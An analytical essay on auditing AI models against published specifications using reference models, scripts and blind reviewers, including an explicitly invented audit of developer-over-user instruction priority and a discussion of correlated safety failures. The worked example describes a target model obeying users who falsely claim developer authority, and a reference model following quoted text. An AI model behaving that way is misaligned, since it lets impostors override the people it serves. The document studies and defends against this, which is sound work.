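For some rules, the reference can be ordinary code. OpenAI built a training dataset called IH-Challenge from conversations with conflicting instructions. It made the tasks simple enough for a short Python script to grade the answers, partly because judge models make mistakes. A programmer could write such a script in hours, and running it costs almost nothing. Like Cedar's executable model, it is short enough to check by reading. It can detect clear breaches of rules about format, length, language or priority,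 but it cannot check whether an answer is objective. An auditor should write new conversations, because OpenAI's models may have trained on the published ones.

An auditor can get a broader reference by putting the whole specification in an existing model's prompt. Willison says Claude's constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, so 10,000 test prompts would use more than 350 million input tokens and cost about $1,050 at an assumed price of $3 per million. This reference covers every rule, and the auditor can update it the same day the specification changes.

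The weakness of prompting is that the model's original training still influences its answers. In Maiya's tests, models dropped characters created by prompting particularly easily when told to stop role-playing. Those models were small, and larger ones probably stick to a prompt better. Still, *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports gaps between specification and behaviour across a wide range of models. The gaps narrowed when the models reasoned about the specification before answering, so an auditor should let the reference model do the same.

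Fine-tuning a model on the specification should make its behaviour more stable, and the computing is cheap. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 32 billion weights. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, training would take about five and a half processor-hours, which might cost $20. Having a leading model write the documents would cost about $600 at $15 per million tokens. Most of the expense would be researchers' time, since Khursheed's results suggest that they would have to test the reference model rule by rule and retrain it where it fell short.

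The team building the second model would also have to decide which parts of the specification to leave out. The Model Spec opens with OpenAI's own goals, including keeping its licence to operate, and OpenAI explains that this part is not an instruction to the model. A reference model trained on the whole document without that distinction might learn to protect OpenAI's interests.

These references differ in what they are likely to share with the target:

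| Reference | Pretraining text | The target's outputs | The specification's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | None, unless the target helped write it | Useful as test cases |
| Prompted model | Probably a lot | Some, if its developer trained on them | All of them, in the prompt |
| Fine-tuned model | Probably a lot | Many, if the target wrote the training data | All of them, unless the auditor holds them back |

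Auditors can easily overlook that a reference model's training data came from the target. Khursheed and colleagues had one Claude model write their training documents and another judge the answers, and Gaebler and colleagues relied on Claude for their list of items. Both choices were reasonable for their purposes, but a reference model built that way to audit Claude would learn Claude's reading of the rules. Its training method might also be similar to Claude's, since Anthropic has trained Claude models on synthetic documents in its experiments. An auditor of Claude should have another company's model write the training data.

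The specification's examples are more useful for testing the reference than for training it. If the auditor holds them back from training, the reference's score on them gives a first estimate of how well it learned the rules. That estimate may be too favourable if the examples are easy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Model Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

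Auditors can introduce a shared fault if they use one summary of the rules both to train the reference model and to judge the differences. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), on voice agents for debt collection, acknowledges this risk in its own evaluation. One formal procedure produced both the training data and the tests, so an agent could learn to break the law from a mistake in the procedure, and the tests would miss it. The researchers therefore checked the procedure separately. In an audit, whoever judges the differences should work from the developer's original text.

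### An audit of one rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System messages from OpenAI rank next, followed by instructions from the developer (the company building a product on the model, which Anthropic calls the operator) and then the user. Guidelines rank last, and context can override them. Quoted text has no authority. When two instructions have the same rank, the later one applies. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version keeps this order but moves a rule about controlling side effects from root to user level.

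Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a target puts developers before users. The reference is another company's open-weight model, fine-tuned on the Model Spec. All the results below are invented.

The auditor writes 1,200 conversations in which the developer and the user make incompatible requests, such as one for answers in French and one for answers in English. The developer's message always comes first, so a model that had only learned to obey the earliest instruction would handle every one correctly. To catch this, the auditor adds 200 conversations in which a user asks for one thing and later asks for something else. Another 200 contain no conflict, to catch a model that ignores users. If the reference model does badly on these 400, it hasn't learned the rule and needs more training before the comparison starts.

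The auditor counts a difference only if one model followed the developer and the other followed the user, which a script can determine, and ignores differences in wording or quality. One breach is a violation even if the model usually complies, so the auditor keeps every difference and repeats the conversation only to see how often it occurs. Two reviewers then read the Model Spec and decide which answer was right, without knowing which model gave it.

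| Target followed | Reference followed | Conversations | Only target wrong | Only reference wrong | Both wrong | Rule unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Developer | 84 | 58 | 6 | – | 20 |
| Developer | User | 60 | 3 | 45 | – | 12 |
| User | User | 36 | – | – | 27 | 9 |
| Developer | Developer | 1,020 | – | – | None in a sample of 300 | None in the sample |

In most of the 58 cases, the user claimed to work for the developer and the target treated the claim as true. In the six reference errors in the same row, the developer's message only quoted a customer's email asking for French, but the reference followed the quoted request.

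The unclear cases include users who say they can't read French. The Model Spec tells models to respect the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. One reviewer might think the developer had assumed all its customers spoke French, and another that the service had to be in French.

Comparing the two models reveals 61 violations by the target. Checking the cases where both followed the user adds 27, for a total of 88, or 7.3% of these deliberately conflicting conversations. If the target should have followed the developer in every unclear case, the total rises to 117, or 9.8%. Both models followed the developer in 1,020 conversations. A sample of 300 of these contained no violations, but the full set could still contain about ten.

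The script could have caught 85 of the 88 violations without a second model, by flagging every answer that followed the user. It would have missed only the three in which the target obeyed quoted text. Training a reference model is therefore hardly worth the effort for a rule that code can check. A second model is more useful for rules that no script can check, such as the one requiring objectivity. But for those rules, shared errors like these 27 would stay hidden unless the auditor also sampled answers on which the models agreed.

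OpenAI might have an innocent explanation for some of the 88. An outside auditor uses the model as a developer does, and the Model Spec warns that developers may not know about system messages OpenAI has added. Those messages outrank the developer's, so when the model appears to violate the spec, it could be obeying an instruction the auditor could not see.

### What outside access can support

Settling that question requires the company's cooperation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

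- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that mainly concerns one system and relies heavily on information from the company. It corresponds to the best current practice.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, and they examine the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 for developers of frontier models generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They define frontier AI auditing as depending on deep access to non-public information, so comparing a public service with a model built from a public document would not qualify. They consider such assessments valuable but insufficient.

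Auditors need internal access to verify claims about security or internal use of models, which nobody can check by sending prompts. The need is weaker when a company claims that its product follows a published rule, because anyone can test that, and the company cannot dismiss a reproducible violation just because the auditor has not seen its files. The auditor could also learn a great deal from modest disclosures, such as the hidden system messages, the version of the specification used in training, and whether any test conversations were in the training data.

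Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring between full audits, because a finding can go out of date within days of a change to a system. Once an auditor has built a reference and a set of private tests, rerunning them after every update would take little extra work. A sudden rise in disagreements could trigger closer inspection by people with more access.

### Safety measures that fail together

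An audit supplements the developer's own training, testing and monitoring. How much protection it adds depends on whether it fails in the same circumstances as they do. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safety measures that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, that probability is 0.1, the same as with a single measure.

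Even a small common cause of failure removes most of the benefit of combining measures. Suppose ten measures each fail 10% of the time, and one in ten of each measure's failures comes from a single cause that defeats all ten. The probability that all ten fail is then at least 0.01, which is 100 million times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding more measures that share this cause cannot bring the probability below 0.01.

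Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many but not all of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and uses broad categories, so it cannot establish how often the methods would fail together. It also leaves out evaluations, which Dung and Mai consider a promising additional protection because evaluations work so differently from training.

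An audit with a second model can easily lose its independence. Suppose a developer uses a judge model to reward compliance during training, and the judge misinterprets a rule. If the auditor uses related models to write the second model's training data and to settle differences between its behavior and that of the developer's model, they may misinterpret the rule in the same way. The developer's tests and the outside audit would then both wrongly find that the developer's model complies.

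Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a less reliable method if its failures coincide less with those of other methods. That is a reason to include ordinary code and human readers in an audit, even where a language model would make fewer mistakes.
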